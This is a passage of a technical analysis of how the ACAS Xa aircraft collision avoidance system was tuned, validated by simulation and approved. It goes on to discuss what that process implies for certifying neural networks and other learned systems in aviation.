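### Whether service records can confirm a risk ratio

FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 per cent and reduced alerts by 65 per cent, in line with EUROCONTROL's results. Airlines could check the reduction in alerts within weeks. At the average US rate, 20,000 flights with TCAS II would produce about 43 RAs. If the studies are right, the same number of flights with ACAS Xa would produce about 15. The difference is large enough for a clear result:

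z = (43 − 15) / √(43 + 15) = 3.7

This corresponds to more than 99.9 per cent confidence, provided that both groups of aircraft fly similar routes.

Confirming the safety gain by counting collisions would take far longer. Showing a 20 per cent reduction in the collision rate with 95 per cent confidence would require about 122 collisions involving aircraft equipped with TCAS II and 98 involving aircraft equipped with ACAS Xa. At one collision per 650 million flight hours, the aircraft with TCAS II would need to fly 79 billion hours, more than a thousand years of the world's present jet traffic, and the aircraft with ACAS Xa would need to fly the same number.

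Counting NMACs would shorten this to about a century if one NMAC in ten is a collision, but the records are too uneven for that. The FAA's public database of reported near-collisions has only 30 entries near Reagan National between 1987 and early 2021, while radar data showed 85 close passes in a little over three years. The two sources use different distance thresholds, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The FAA also counts any event that a pilot considered a collision hazard, so its "near midair collisions" are not the same as those in simulations.

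Radar could provide more consistent counts, but a risk ratio also requires the number of NMACs that would have happened without the system. Morast describes two airliners over Atlanta in the summer of 2026 that came within seconds of colliding before TCAS intervened. To count this as a prevented collision, an analyst has to estimate what the pilots and controllers would have done without TCAS, which again requires simulation.

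Service records are better for finding errors in a simulation's assumptions. Recorded pilot responses and sensor errors can then replace the simulator's standard values.

The main American and European encounter models leave out flight below 1,000 feet, so the Washington collision does not contradict the published risk ratios, but it does show that those ratios can't describe a whole flight. Suppose a fifth of an airliner's collision risk arises below the height limit, where the system gives no RAs, and the risk ratio above the limit is 0.05. If TAs don't change the risk below the limit, the ratio for the whole flight is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, nearly five times the ratio above the limit. Halving the ratio above the limit would reduce the whole-flight ratio only to 0.22.

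## How simulation results led to the approval of ACAS Xa

Regulators approved ACAS Xa before any airline had used it in regular service, so they had to rely mostly on simulations. The developers and the European reviewers judged the results mainly by comparing ACAS Xa with TCAS II.

### From simulation results to an approved unit

RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, jointly wrote the standard for ACAS Xa. Their committees include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilot and controller unions. In the usual process, according to Katz and colleagues, the design team regularly shows the committees its latest simulation results, other members often run their own evaluations, and the committees publish a standard once they agree.

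The ACAS Xa standard, or MOPS, came out in October 2018. It doesn't just say how well the system must perform. It gives the logic itself, as 362 algorithms in the programming language Julia, which fill 489 pages by Stroeve's count. The logic tables take up another 80 megabytes, and RTCA is their only distributor. Approval then has four steps:

1. A regulator issues a technical order that tells manufacturers to follow the standard, with any changes it wants. The FAA's order for ACAS Xa dates from February 2020.
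2. A manufacturer builds a unit and shows that it meets the order.
3. For each type of aircraft, the manufacturer shows that the installation is airworthy and receives a certificate for it.
4. Regulators publish procedures and training guidance for pilots and controllers. ICAO adds the system to its international standards so that other countries will accept it.

The evidence that ACAS Xa prevents collisions applies to the logic that all manufacturers share, so a manufacturer only has to prove that its unit conforms to the standard, without repeating the millions of simulated encounters. SESAR's *ACAS Xa European acceptability framework*, a 2019 note from Europe's air traffic research programme, adds one check that TCAS II didn't need, to confirm that RTCA's tables haven't been corrupted before the manufacturer loads them.

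This arrangement lets one large set of simulations serve every manufacturer, but a fault in the shared logic would be in every unit. A manufacturer can update the logic by loading a new table, but the old simulation results don't automatically apply to the new table.

The standard omits the probability model and the penalties that the developers used to calculate the tables. Outside researchers can therefore test the tables, but they can't use the standard to recalculate them or to find out which penalty caused a strange advisory. Zou and colleagues point out that the optimisation method is well established, so the main question for validation is whether the model represents reality and the penalties represent what people want.

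### Fifteen months of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how Lincoln Laboratory adjusted the penalties. The team produced nine versions of the logic in 15 months. For each version, it calculated a table, ran ACAS X and TCAS II on the same encounters, listed where ACAS X did worse, and ranked the problems. It then changed the penalties that seemed responsible, or added new ones, and calculated the next table.

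The team measured safety with millions of encounters from the American encounter model and used a European model as an additional check. It measured alerts with more than 100,000 recorded TCAS encounters from 21 busy areas around US airports. It also inspected hundreds of encounters one by one.

| Problem in early versions | Change | Ninth version compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| More "climb" and "descend" RAs than TCAS II, despite fewer alerts overall | Higher penalty for alerting, and a new one that grows with the required change in vertical rate | 28% fewer |
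| Nearly five times as many reversals | Higher penalty for the first reversal, infinite penalty for any later one | About two-thirds fewer |
| 54% more altitude crossings | Repeated adjustment to allow crossings only where the aircraft are closing fast vertically | 53% fewer |

In one encounter, the first version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The original penalties did not discourage such behaviour enough. The optimiser found the best logic for the penalties it was given, and people had to examine the results to find which penalties were missing.

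The team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS II on every measure. The ninth version failed on one measure because it strengthened its advisories 6 per cent more often than TCAS II. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS II often starts with a climb or descent and weakens it later.

The penalties also reflected American priorities. About half of the TCAS alerts recorded near US airports came from aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically while their pilots kept each other in sight. The team set out to reduce these alerts, and cut them by 67 per cent. Such procedures are rare outside the United States. SESAR later listed as a European concern that ACAS Xa did not issue preventive RAs, which tell pilots not to change their vertical rate, when two level aircraft crossed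 500 feet apart. The same design choice probably explains both the reduction in alerts and the European concern.

### Finding good penalties with fewer simulations

Simulating millions of encounters for every possible set of penalties would take too long. Engineers instead run a few full simulations, fit a surrogate model (a fast approximation of the simulation) to the results, and use it to decide which set of penalties to simulate next.

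Suppose a single penalty can vary, and a score combines collisions and alerts, with lower being better. Full simulations give scores of 9, 6 and 12 for penalties of 1, 2 and 4. The curve through these points is

score = 2x² − 9x + 16

and its lowest point is at x = 2.25. The engineers simulate that value next, add the result and fit the curve again. Real surrogate models handle many penalties at once, but a smooth approximation can still miss a sudden change in behaviour, so the final choice needs a full simulation.

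Someone must also decide how many extra alerts are worth one fewer NMAC. Most people can't answer that directly, but they can say which of two outcomes they prefer. In an invented example, design A results in 30 NMACs and 600 alerts, and design B results in 36 NMACs and 400 alerts. Someone who prefers A thinks avoiding six NMACs is worth 200 extra alerts, so one NMAC must count for more than 33 alerts. Further comparisons narrow the range of possible values. Katz and colleagues describe this as a way to find a balance that suits the FAA, SESAR, equipment makers and pilot associations. The comparisons can reveal disagreement among these groups but can't determine whose preference should prevail.

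### The risk of tuning a system to its tests

A system that developers repeatedly adjust on one set of simulations may perform better in those simulations than in real traffic. This can happen in two ways, and simulating more encounters prevents only one of them.

Luck can make the version that scores best in simulation look safer than it is. If nine versions are equally safe but each safety estimate has a random error of 10 per cent, the best-scoring version will look about 15 per cent safer than it is, on average. With an error of 1 per cent, it will look about 1.5 per cent safer. Simulating millions of encounters makes the error small, so luck matters little for estimates of overall risk, though it can still matter for rare kinds of encounter.

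The other is that the logic may come to depend on mistakes in the model. If simulated intruders never climb faster than 5,000 feet per minute, a penalty that causes trouble only when intruders climb faster will look harmless, however many encounters the team simulates. Stroeve warns about models of sensors and pilots for the same reason.

### How independent the European study was

EUROCONTROL's 2022 study is the main answer to this worry. It used European radar data, a new encounter model and a different simulator, but it relied on American work in several ways.

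| Part of the study | Europe's own work | Shared with the American work |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic data | Radar recordings from nine countries | – |
| Encounter model | New variables, aircraft classes and removal of past RAs | Lincoln Laboratory's basic design, and its review of sample encounters |
| Simulator | CAVEAT, from Dutch and Spanish developers | TCAS II code from MITRE, a US research organisation |
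| ACAS Xa logic | Two separate programs, in C and Julia | Algorithms and tables from the joint standard |
| Pilot behaviour | – | ICAO's standard pilot |
| Final tracking software and encounters with several aircraft | Simulation of recorded encounters with an earlier version showed no tracking problems | American validation |

EUROCONTROL had to use the same ACAS Xa tables as the developers, because it was testing those tables. Using the same pilot model is a more serious limitation. If the developers tuned ACAS Xa to pilots who respond after exactly five seconds, a European test with the same pilot model can't reveal this.

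Europe had also been involved in the development. The American team used a European encounter model during the first 15 months. SESAR then tested five successive versions, Runs 11 to 15, in 17 sets of fast simulations and one test with pilots, and sent its concerns to the FAA. A member of its team also helped to set up and analyse an FAA flight trial. This feedback probably improved the design, but it also meant that Europe later evaluated a system it had helped to shape.

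SESAR's concerns about Run 15 included more altitude crossings and more complicated sequences of RAs than with TCAS II. In 2022, EUROCONTROL found fewer of both in its synthetic encounters. Both the logic and the encounter model had changed in the meantime, the logic through a revision called Change Proposal 1, so it isn't clear from the two studies alone which change caused the difference.

Later American and European simulations found similar advantages for ACAS Xa over TCAS II. The FAA studies that the NTSB cites found a 20 per cent improvement, and EUROCONTROL found that the final system's risk ratio was 16 to 24 per cent lower. This is good evidence against severe overfitting to American simulations in the overall result, because such overfitting should make the advantage smaller in European ones. However, shared assumptions about pilots could make both figures too high. The ninth version,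 from 2013, had a risk ratio 59 per cent lower than that of TCAS II on the American model. Changes to the logic or the test conditions could explain why the later figures are smaller.

The evidence is less reassuring for some kinds of encounter, such as vertical chases with unequipped intruders. In these, the "level off" fault appeared mostly at climb or descent rates that the 2008 American model leaves out. Separate data helped EUROCONTROL find this weakness, which developers could easily have missed, but only after the standard had been published.

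### What Europe asked of ACAS Xa

SESAR had set acceptance criteria in 2015, most of which compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1. The ten most important criteria, called Priority 1, were meant to be "absolutely satisfied". ACAS Xa could miss a Priority 2 criterion if it made up for this elsewhere.

Several Priority 1 criteria required an improvement of at least 5 per cent, for example in the overall risk ratio and the number of RAs. SESAR derived the safety threshold from its target of 4 per cent fewer mid-air collisions, though it hoped for 25 per cent. Other Priority 1 criteria required only that ACAS Xa be no worse, for example in the number of NMACs it induced.

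SESAR had written the criteria to guide the development of ACAS Xa, and its document stated that it did not specifically address deployment. EUROCONTROL therefore used the criteria as a guide and applied its own, looser test, which required no deterioration on average and no serious deterioration in any area it examined.

EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa met seven of the ten Priority 1 criteria at least partly, showed no significant difference on one, and missed two at least partly. One of the missed criteria required 5 per cent less risk than with TCAS II in encounters between two equipped aircraft. ACAS Xa showed no significant overall improvement in these encounters and did worse between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. The 5 per cent target made little practical sense, because TCAS II left only about four of the original 2,280 near mid-air collisions. The criteria also allowed a marginal deterioration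 in some altitude bands if the overall benefit was substantial.

EUROCONTROL's report is inconsistent on a further criterion, which limits "climb" and "descend" RAs for level aircraft when another aircraft levels off 1,000 feet away. In the detailed results, ACAS Xa issued more of these RAs in synthetic encounters, but the summary table lists a reduction of 34.5 per cent. There were too few recorded encounters to determine which is correct. Such RAs are rare, but they send an aircraft away from its assigned altitude when it was already safe.

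### The very close encounters without an RA

The other missed criterion required at least 95 per cent of very close encounters to produce a corrective RA, which tells the pilot to change the aircraft's vertical rate. An encounter is very close if the aircraft pass within half a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically in the airspace around airports, or within one nautical mile and 600 feet at cruising levels.

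EUROCONTROL found 86 such encounters in its 12 million hours of radar data. Five per cent of 86 is 4.3, so the criterion allowed four of them without a corrective RA.

| System | Very close encounters without a corrective RA | Share with one |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | At most 4 | At least 95% |
| TCAS II | 2 | 98% |
| ACAS Xa | 13 | 85% |

The miss is unlikely to be due to chance. If ACAS Xa failed to alert in 5 per cent of such encounters, the probability of 13 or more failures in 86 encounters would be about 1 in 1,900, using the same Poisson approximation as EUROCONTROL. The difference from TCAS II is also significant at more than 99 per cent confidence, whether or not the 13 include the two encounters in which TCAS II did not alert.

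In all 13 cases, the aircraft were converging very slowly. At a closing speed of 30 knots, two aircraft half a nautical mile apart take a minute to meet. ACAS Xa has time to wait in such cases, while TCAS II probably alerts more readily because of its minimum-distance rule.

The operational working groups of RTCA and EUROCAE accepted the result as part of a trade-off that reduced both alerts and collision risk. EUROCONTROL agreed that the silent encounters had no substantial effect on collision risk, and recommended that pilots learn to expect them.

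There is a reasonable case for this. An RA may not have been necessary, because an aircraft 400 feet above another is well outside the 100 feet that defines an NMAC. In the same radar data, ACAS Xa issued 986 fewer RAs than TCAS II and issued none in 11 more very close encounters, or about 90 fewer RAs for each additional very close encounter without one.

But the overall fall in collision risk doesn't prove that it was safe to issue no alert in these encounters, because gains elsewhere could hide a small loss. A more direct test would run both systems on slowly converging encounters alone and count the NMACs. Such a test is worthwhile because Zou and colleagues found the worst cases for their own version of ACAS Xu in slow convergence. This was also the only Priority 1 safety criterion that EUROCONTROL measured on recorded traffic, so the result depends less on an encounter model than the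 others do.

The working groups' argument also doesn't fully address the criterion's purpose. SESAR wanted to avoid very close encounters in which pilots would want an RA and not get one. A pilot who sees another aircraft 300 feet below and hears no alert may lose trust in the system, even if the danger is small. Training might help, but the simulations can't show whether it will.

The acceptance would be more convincing if the working groups had set a new limit before seeing the result. SESAR had reported in 2019 that ACAS Xa produced twice as many of these silent encounters as TCAS II. The committees that judged the trade-off acceptable had also written the standard, so they weren't independent reviewers, though their members included people with the operational experience to judge it.

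### What "no worse than TCAS II" can establish

EUROCONTROL looked for measures on which ACAS Xa was significantly worse, rather than trying to prove that it was better on every measure. Finding none would not prove that the two systems were equally safe.

Suppose both systems face the same encounters. The old one leaves 20 NMACs and the new one 24, of which 14 happen with both. That leaves six NMACs only with the old system and ten only with the new one:

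z = (10 − 6) / √(10 + 6) = 1.0

The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 50 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that a system is no worse, analysts have to choose the largest increase they would accept, then run enough encounters to rule out anything larger. EUROCONTROL has strong evidence for its main result, an improvement in overall risk. For rare events and individual altitude layers, however, "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few cases.

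Regulators already accept TCAS II, so they can compare ACAS Xa with it instead of agreeing on an absolute collision rate, which would require reliable figures for how often aircraft get into danger and how pilots respond. Simulation errors that affect both systems equally also cancel out in the comparison, though Stroeve's results suggest that some errors affect the two systems differently.

In 2022 EUROCONTROL recommended that Europe accept ACAS Xa and monitor it closely in service. The European Union accepted it in March 2025, more than six years after the standard was published, by amending a regulation that had specifically required TCAS II version 7.1. Computer optimisation had made the logic much faster to revise, but had not shortened the process of agreeing that the result was acceptable.

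A new system can also meet the standard of "no worse than TCAS II" while keeping some of its weaknesses. ACAS Xa has the same height limits, so in Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of the Washington collision it gave no RA either.

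## What the ACAS X experience shows about certifying learned systems

Regulators approved ACAS Xa although no engineer chose the individual numbers in the table that determines its advice. Nobody chooses the individual numbers in a neural network either, so ACAS Xa could be a model for certifying systems that learn. But a table is easier to check than a network, and the rules for networks in aircraft are still mostly drafts.

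### Tracing code to requirements

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, relies on written requirements. Engineers break each aircraft function down into system requirements and then software requirements, and link every piece of code to the requirement it fulfils. They test each requirement, check whether the tests have run all the code, and remove or justify any code they can't trace to a requirement.

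TCAS II fits this method well. For example, the rule that a descending aircraft gets no RAs below 900 feet is written as a requirement, implemented as a comparison in the code, and tested just above and below 900 feet. Stroeve counts 744 pages of diagrams in the TCAS II standard that define such rules and their thresholds.

In ACAS X, the method works for the code that reads the table but not for the numbers in it. In the small dynamic programming example near the start, waiting had an expected cost of 0.0105. No requirement specifies that number, which follows from the assumed behaviour of aircraft and pilots, the penalties, and every later step of the calculation.

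The ACAS X standard makes the table of numbers itself the requirement. For ACAS Xu, those numbers fill 5 gigabytes, in addition to 582 written algorithms. A manufacturer shows that its copy matches RTCA's file and that its code reads the file correctly. Software assurance then can't establish whether the numbers give good advice, which matters most, so that has to be tested by simulation.

Code coverage also becomes a less useful measure of testing. A few lookups can run every line of the code that reads a table, and a single input can run all the multiplication code in a network, yet the system's advice in other situations remains largely untested.

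*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee that is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, describes two further problems with networks. People can't directly understand a complex learned design, and its details don't trace back to the functions it has to perform. A table entry affects only situations near its own grid point, but each number in a network can affect advice in many unrelated situations, so retraining the network to correct one fault may introduce another elsewhere.

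### What a fixed table still allows

A computer can check every entry in a lookup table because the number of entries is finite. Jeannin and colleagues did this for 648 billion states of an early ACAS X table. A neural network accepts any combination of inputs within its range, so a computer could never finish testing them one by one.

The table's behaviour between entries is also limited. ACAS X interpolates, so for a situation a fraction f of the way from one grid point to the next,

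score = (1 − f) × score at the first point + f × score at the second

The result always lies between the two stored scores. A network can match the table at both points and still go wrong between them. Suppose the table's score is 0 at x = 1 and at x = 2. This small network matches it at both points:

score = 40 × max(0, x − 1) − 80 × max(0, x − 1.5)

But at x = 1.5, the network gives 20 instead of 0. Tests at the grid points would miss this error, and only a test between them or a proof for the whole interval would reveal it.

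Interpolation limits the scores but not the advice. In this invented example, the lowest score wins:

| Advisory | First grid point | Halfway | Second grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Descend | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The table advises a climb at one point and a descent at the other, but halfway between them it advises no manoeuvre. Checking every entry therefore doesn't cover all the advice ACAS X can give.

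Manufacturers can copy a table or a trained network exactly, checking the copy against the original bit by bit. A network whose numbers stay fixed after training gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between processors. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the committee's European half, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but that description doesn't fit such a network.

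Training a network is harder to reproduce than dynamic programming, because a second training run usually starts from different random numbers and produces a different network. Repeating the dynamic programming with the same model and penalties produces the same table, but outside researchers can't do this for ACAS X because the published standard leaves out both.

### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

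The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance. It replaces part of the usual link between requirements and code with "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. The developer must also define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network has to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain guides the choice of training data.

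| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published in March 2024 | AI that assists people or works with them |
| EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, published in November 2025 | AI that assists people or works with them |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed in June 2026, comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
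| FAA's roadmap | Published in 2024 | Principles and plans for AI safety |
| ARP6983/ED-324, from SAE and EUROCAE | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning with no changes after training |

EASA's proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two stages, with three months for public comment. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In September 2026 EASA was still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

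EASA groups AI systems by their degree of human involvement. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems make decisions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. By this description, a network that gives RAs to a pilot would be Level 1, and one that steers a drone would be Level 2 or 3.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions for developers. What should the system not be used for? Does the validation evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? How representative are the data? How will the operator detect declining performance or a change in the incoming data after deployment? EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk, but the paper doesn't specify how many simulations are enough.

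Stroeve points out that EASA's definition of AI includes TCAS II, because the definition covers any technology that produces recommendations for objectives set by people. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish systems that existing methods can handle from those that need new ones.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is more general and doesn't specify how much simulation or data coverage a developer needs. It favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on industry standards, and it separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service.

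The SAE and EUROCAE standard is meant to supply the detailed engineering process. Developers must set performance and data-quality requirements for the system as a whole, and then show that the network performs well enough, with an acceptable level of error. The committee received about 1,800 comments from a first ballot that closed in April 2025. It then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE now plans to publish the standard at the end of 2026 and two companion reports, one on use cases and one on reinforcement learning, in June 2027.

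The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. It would therefore cover a network trained to copy an ACAS X table, but not one that learns by trial and error in a simulator.

The draft also applies only up to assurance level C. Aviation assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. Wrong advice from a collision avoidance system can cause a collision, so a network that controls the advice on its own may need a higher level than the draft allows. Engineers can sometimes give a component a lower level if an independent component guards against its errors, which is another reason to pair a network with a simpler backup.

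### Trying to show complete coverage

EASA's 2024 guidance calls for test data that cover the whole operational design domain with the necessary completeness, but doesn't specify how to demonstrate this. Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, tried to work out a method and applied it to VerticalCAS, a simplified research system modelled on ACAS X (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*).

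Each input was divided into ranges, or bins, with 100 for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for the time to closest approach and nine for the previous advisory. This gives 55,296,000 combinations. A combination counts as covered if at least one tested situation falls into it.

The researchers then reduced the number of combinations:

| Step | Combinations left |
|---|---|
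| All five inputs | 55,296,000 |
| Ignore the previous advisory and keep the intruder in level flight | 192,000 |
| Remove situations that can't lead to a conflict in the time left, or in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically | 76,416 |
| Covered by existing simulations | 2,001 |

Part of the last reduction comes from the limit on the ownship's vertical speed. The ownship can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 533 feet in 10 seconds. An NMAC requires a vertical separation of less than 100 feet, so the researchers could leave out every situation with 10 seconds to go and more than 633 feet of vertical separation.

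The existing simulations contained 1.97 million recorded situations but covered only 2.6 per cent of the remaining combinations. Stefani and colleagues had expected a low figure, because nobody had designed those simulations to cover the whole domain. Their program lists the missing combinations so that engineers can simulate them next.

The reductions are open to question, however. Stefani and colleagues say that they kept every safety-relevant combination, but the previous advisory can matter a great deal. Boniol and colleagues found that two safety properties failed only in ACAS Xu tables used after an earlier advisory. Removing every case in which the ownship moves away from the intruder's altitude is safe only because the intruder stays level. The same rule would have removed a case in which Jeannin and colleagues found a fault, where the ownship was below the intruder and descending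 but the intruder was descending faster.

Complete coverage would still not prove that the system is safe. Stefani and colleagues stress that a combination counts as covered once somebody has tested it, even if the network gave the wrong advice. The method also gives very rare combinations the same weight as common ones. It therefore complements random simulation, which concentrates on common situations and can miss rare ones.

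The task gets harder quickly as inputs are added. Restoring the two simplified inputs of VerticalCAS would multiply the 192,000 combinations by 288. Stefani and colleagues suggest grouping related inputs, using larger bins where precision matters less, and leaving out very unlikely combinations if the regulator agrees. They haven't yet demonstrated this on a system with many inputs.

### A neural ACAS Xu with the table as a fallback

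In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), a team that included Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, proposed a way to certify a neural ACAS Xu. The purpose was again to save memory, since few chips suitable for aircraft can hold the 4 gigabytes of tables. Pagetti (2023), a researcher at ONERA, put the networks at about 3 megabytes.

Networks alone would sometimes give different advice from the tables. The team therefore kept small parts of the original tables for situations in which the networks might be wrong. The design works as follows:

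1. Before flight, a program divides the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points in the table.
2. For each box, verification tools look for advisories that the network could give somewhere inside but that the table doesn't give at any corner.
3. If there is no such advisory, the box passes. The program stores the boxes that fail, or that it can't prove safe, together with the matching parts of the table.
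4. In flight, a check module finds the box that the aircraft are in. It uses the table if the box is on the stored list, and the network otherwise.

If the table advises a weak left turn at some corners of a box and a strong left turn at the others, the network is allowed to advise either one anywhere in the box. If it could advise a right turn at even one point, the box would fail.

The team deliberately trained the networks to fit the table as closely as possible and tested them on the same data. This is normally bad practice, because a network can memorise its examples and then do badly on new ones. Here the table contains the required answer for every grid point, so none are left to test, and the box check covers the space between them.

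To limit computing time, the team fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only situations with no vertical separation left. This gave 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast tool, settled the easy ones in about 15 minutes, and exact tools, including Reluplex, took 48 to 63 hours for the rest. The difficult boxes were mostly those where ACAS Xu orders a turn, which are also the most important.

The memory needed for the stored boxes depends heavily on the choice of network. A network of the earlier Stanford design requires storing about 41,000 boxes, or 13 per cent of the total, while each of the team's own two designs requires only about 170.

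### The safety argument and its gaps

The team set out its reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument of about 120 elements that links each claim to evidence and records reasons the claim might be wrong. The central argument is that authorities have already accepted the ACAS Xu tables, so the tables can serve as the requirement. If the hybrid system gives the same advice, it should be as safe as the original.

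Comparing the hybrid with the whole table is a stronger basis for certification than testing the ten properties that researchers had checked with Reluplex, because it avoids having to decide which properties matter. The team argued that those properties had no clear link to the ACAS Xu standard and were too few to support certification.

The check does not establish the team's claim that its method guarantees exactly the same outputs as the table. In about 13 per cent of the boxes, the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the check allows the network to give any of them. The network could therefore give a weak turn where interpolation in the table would give a strong one, or switch between permitted advisories from one second to the next. The team planned further simulations and an analysis of whole encounters, which could reveal such problems.

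The box check also compares only the final advice for an exactly known position, whereas in flight ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible positions and adds other costs. A network can give the right advice at every position and still have slightly wrong scores, which could change the advice after averaging. Julian and colleagues had a related problem when their first networks responded wrongly to costs added in flight.

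The fixed speeds are another limitation. The team thought they were the worst case "most of the time", which is not enough for a proof. Allowing all speeds would require 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the exact tools would need eight to ten months on the same equipment, or less time with many processors. That is feasible, but the system also has to handle different amounts of time until vertical separation is lost, which would multiply the work again.

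In 2022 some of the same researchers adapted the argument to the future SAE and EUROCAE standard in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022). They cautioned that this was their own reading of an unfinished draft and that parts of the argument might have to change. Their work is therefore a proposal for how certification could work, and no authority has used it to certify a neural ACAS Xu.

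The case for using a network here has also weakened, because the binary decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues save a similar amount of memory, though they do not store the scores.

### Is ACAS X a usable precedent?

Katz and colleagues regard the change from written rules to ACAS X's optimised table as a significant step towards regulators accepting more complex decision-making systems. They also see lessons for ships, road vehicles and spacecraft, for example in keeping satellites away from debris. But they expect neural networks to need new certification processes that take account of the wider system around them.

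Stroeve also sees continuity, since a pilot notices little difference between advice from written rules and advice from an optimised table. He thinks both kinds of system need testing together with their sensors and pilots. His call for validation independent of the designers' simulations applies equally to learned systems.

The main objection to the precedent is that collision avoidance is an unusually convenient problem. Katz and colleagues explain that the designers had to keep the number of variables small for the optimisation to work. The comparison below includes a network that finds other aircraft in camera images, as some drones have to do.

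| | ACAS Xa | Network that copies a table | Network that finds aircraft in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Five quantities for vertical advice | Seven quantities | Thousands of pixels or more |
| Reference for comparison | TCAS II | The approved table | People's labels on a sample of images |
| Recorded data | Millions of flight hours of radar | The same radar data, plus every table entry | Images from a limited range of weather, light and backgrounds |
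| Failure | An NMAC, defined by two distances | Advice that differs from the table | A missed or false detection, whose importance depends on the situation |

A network that copies a table is even easier to judge than ACAS Xa was, because the table gives the right answer at every grid point. ACAS Xa is a strong precedent for certifying such a network, but the precedent applies to few systems, since someone must first have produced and validated the table.

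The precedent is much weaker for the image network. Even for a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. No test could cover them all, and dividing each pixel's values into bins would be meaningless. Developers could describe the images by a few conditions, such as distance, weather and brightness, but two images taken in the same conditions can still differ in ways that affect the network. Katz and colleagues note that such sensors can be difficult to model, so a realistic simulation is also harder to build.

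A network that learns collision avoidance by trial and error falls between these cases. It could have the same few inputs as ACAS X, be tested in the same simulated encounters, and be compared with an approved system. But it would have no table defining the right advice in each situation, so its developers would have to rely on simulations, failure searches and proofs of particular properties. The first edition of the SAE and EUROCAE standard won't cover such a network.

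Even within the ACAS X family, the precedent is weaker for ACAS Xu and Xr. They use the same optimisation method as ACAS Xa, but the evidence about the traffic around them is poorer. A learned system in a new kind of traffic would have the same problem, no matter how well engineers understood its network.

ACAS Xa has hardly any service record, so monitoring is also a less tested part of the precedent than it may appear. The precedent shows that regulators will accept an optimised system on simulated evidence, but it does not yet show whether the simulations predicted the system's performance correctly.

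The new rules could improve on the ACAS X process in one respect. EASA wants developers to declare the conditions in which a system must work and to show that their tests cover those conditions. If the developers of ACAS Xa had listed the vertical rates it had to handle, they might have noticed before they published the standard that the 2008 American encounter model left out the fastest climbs and descents.
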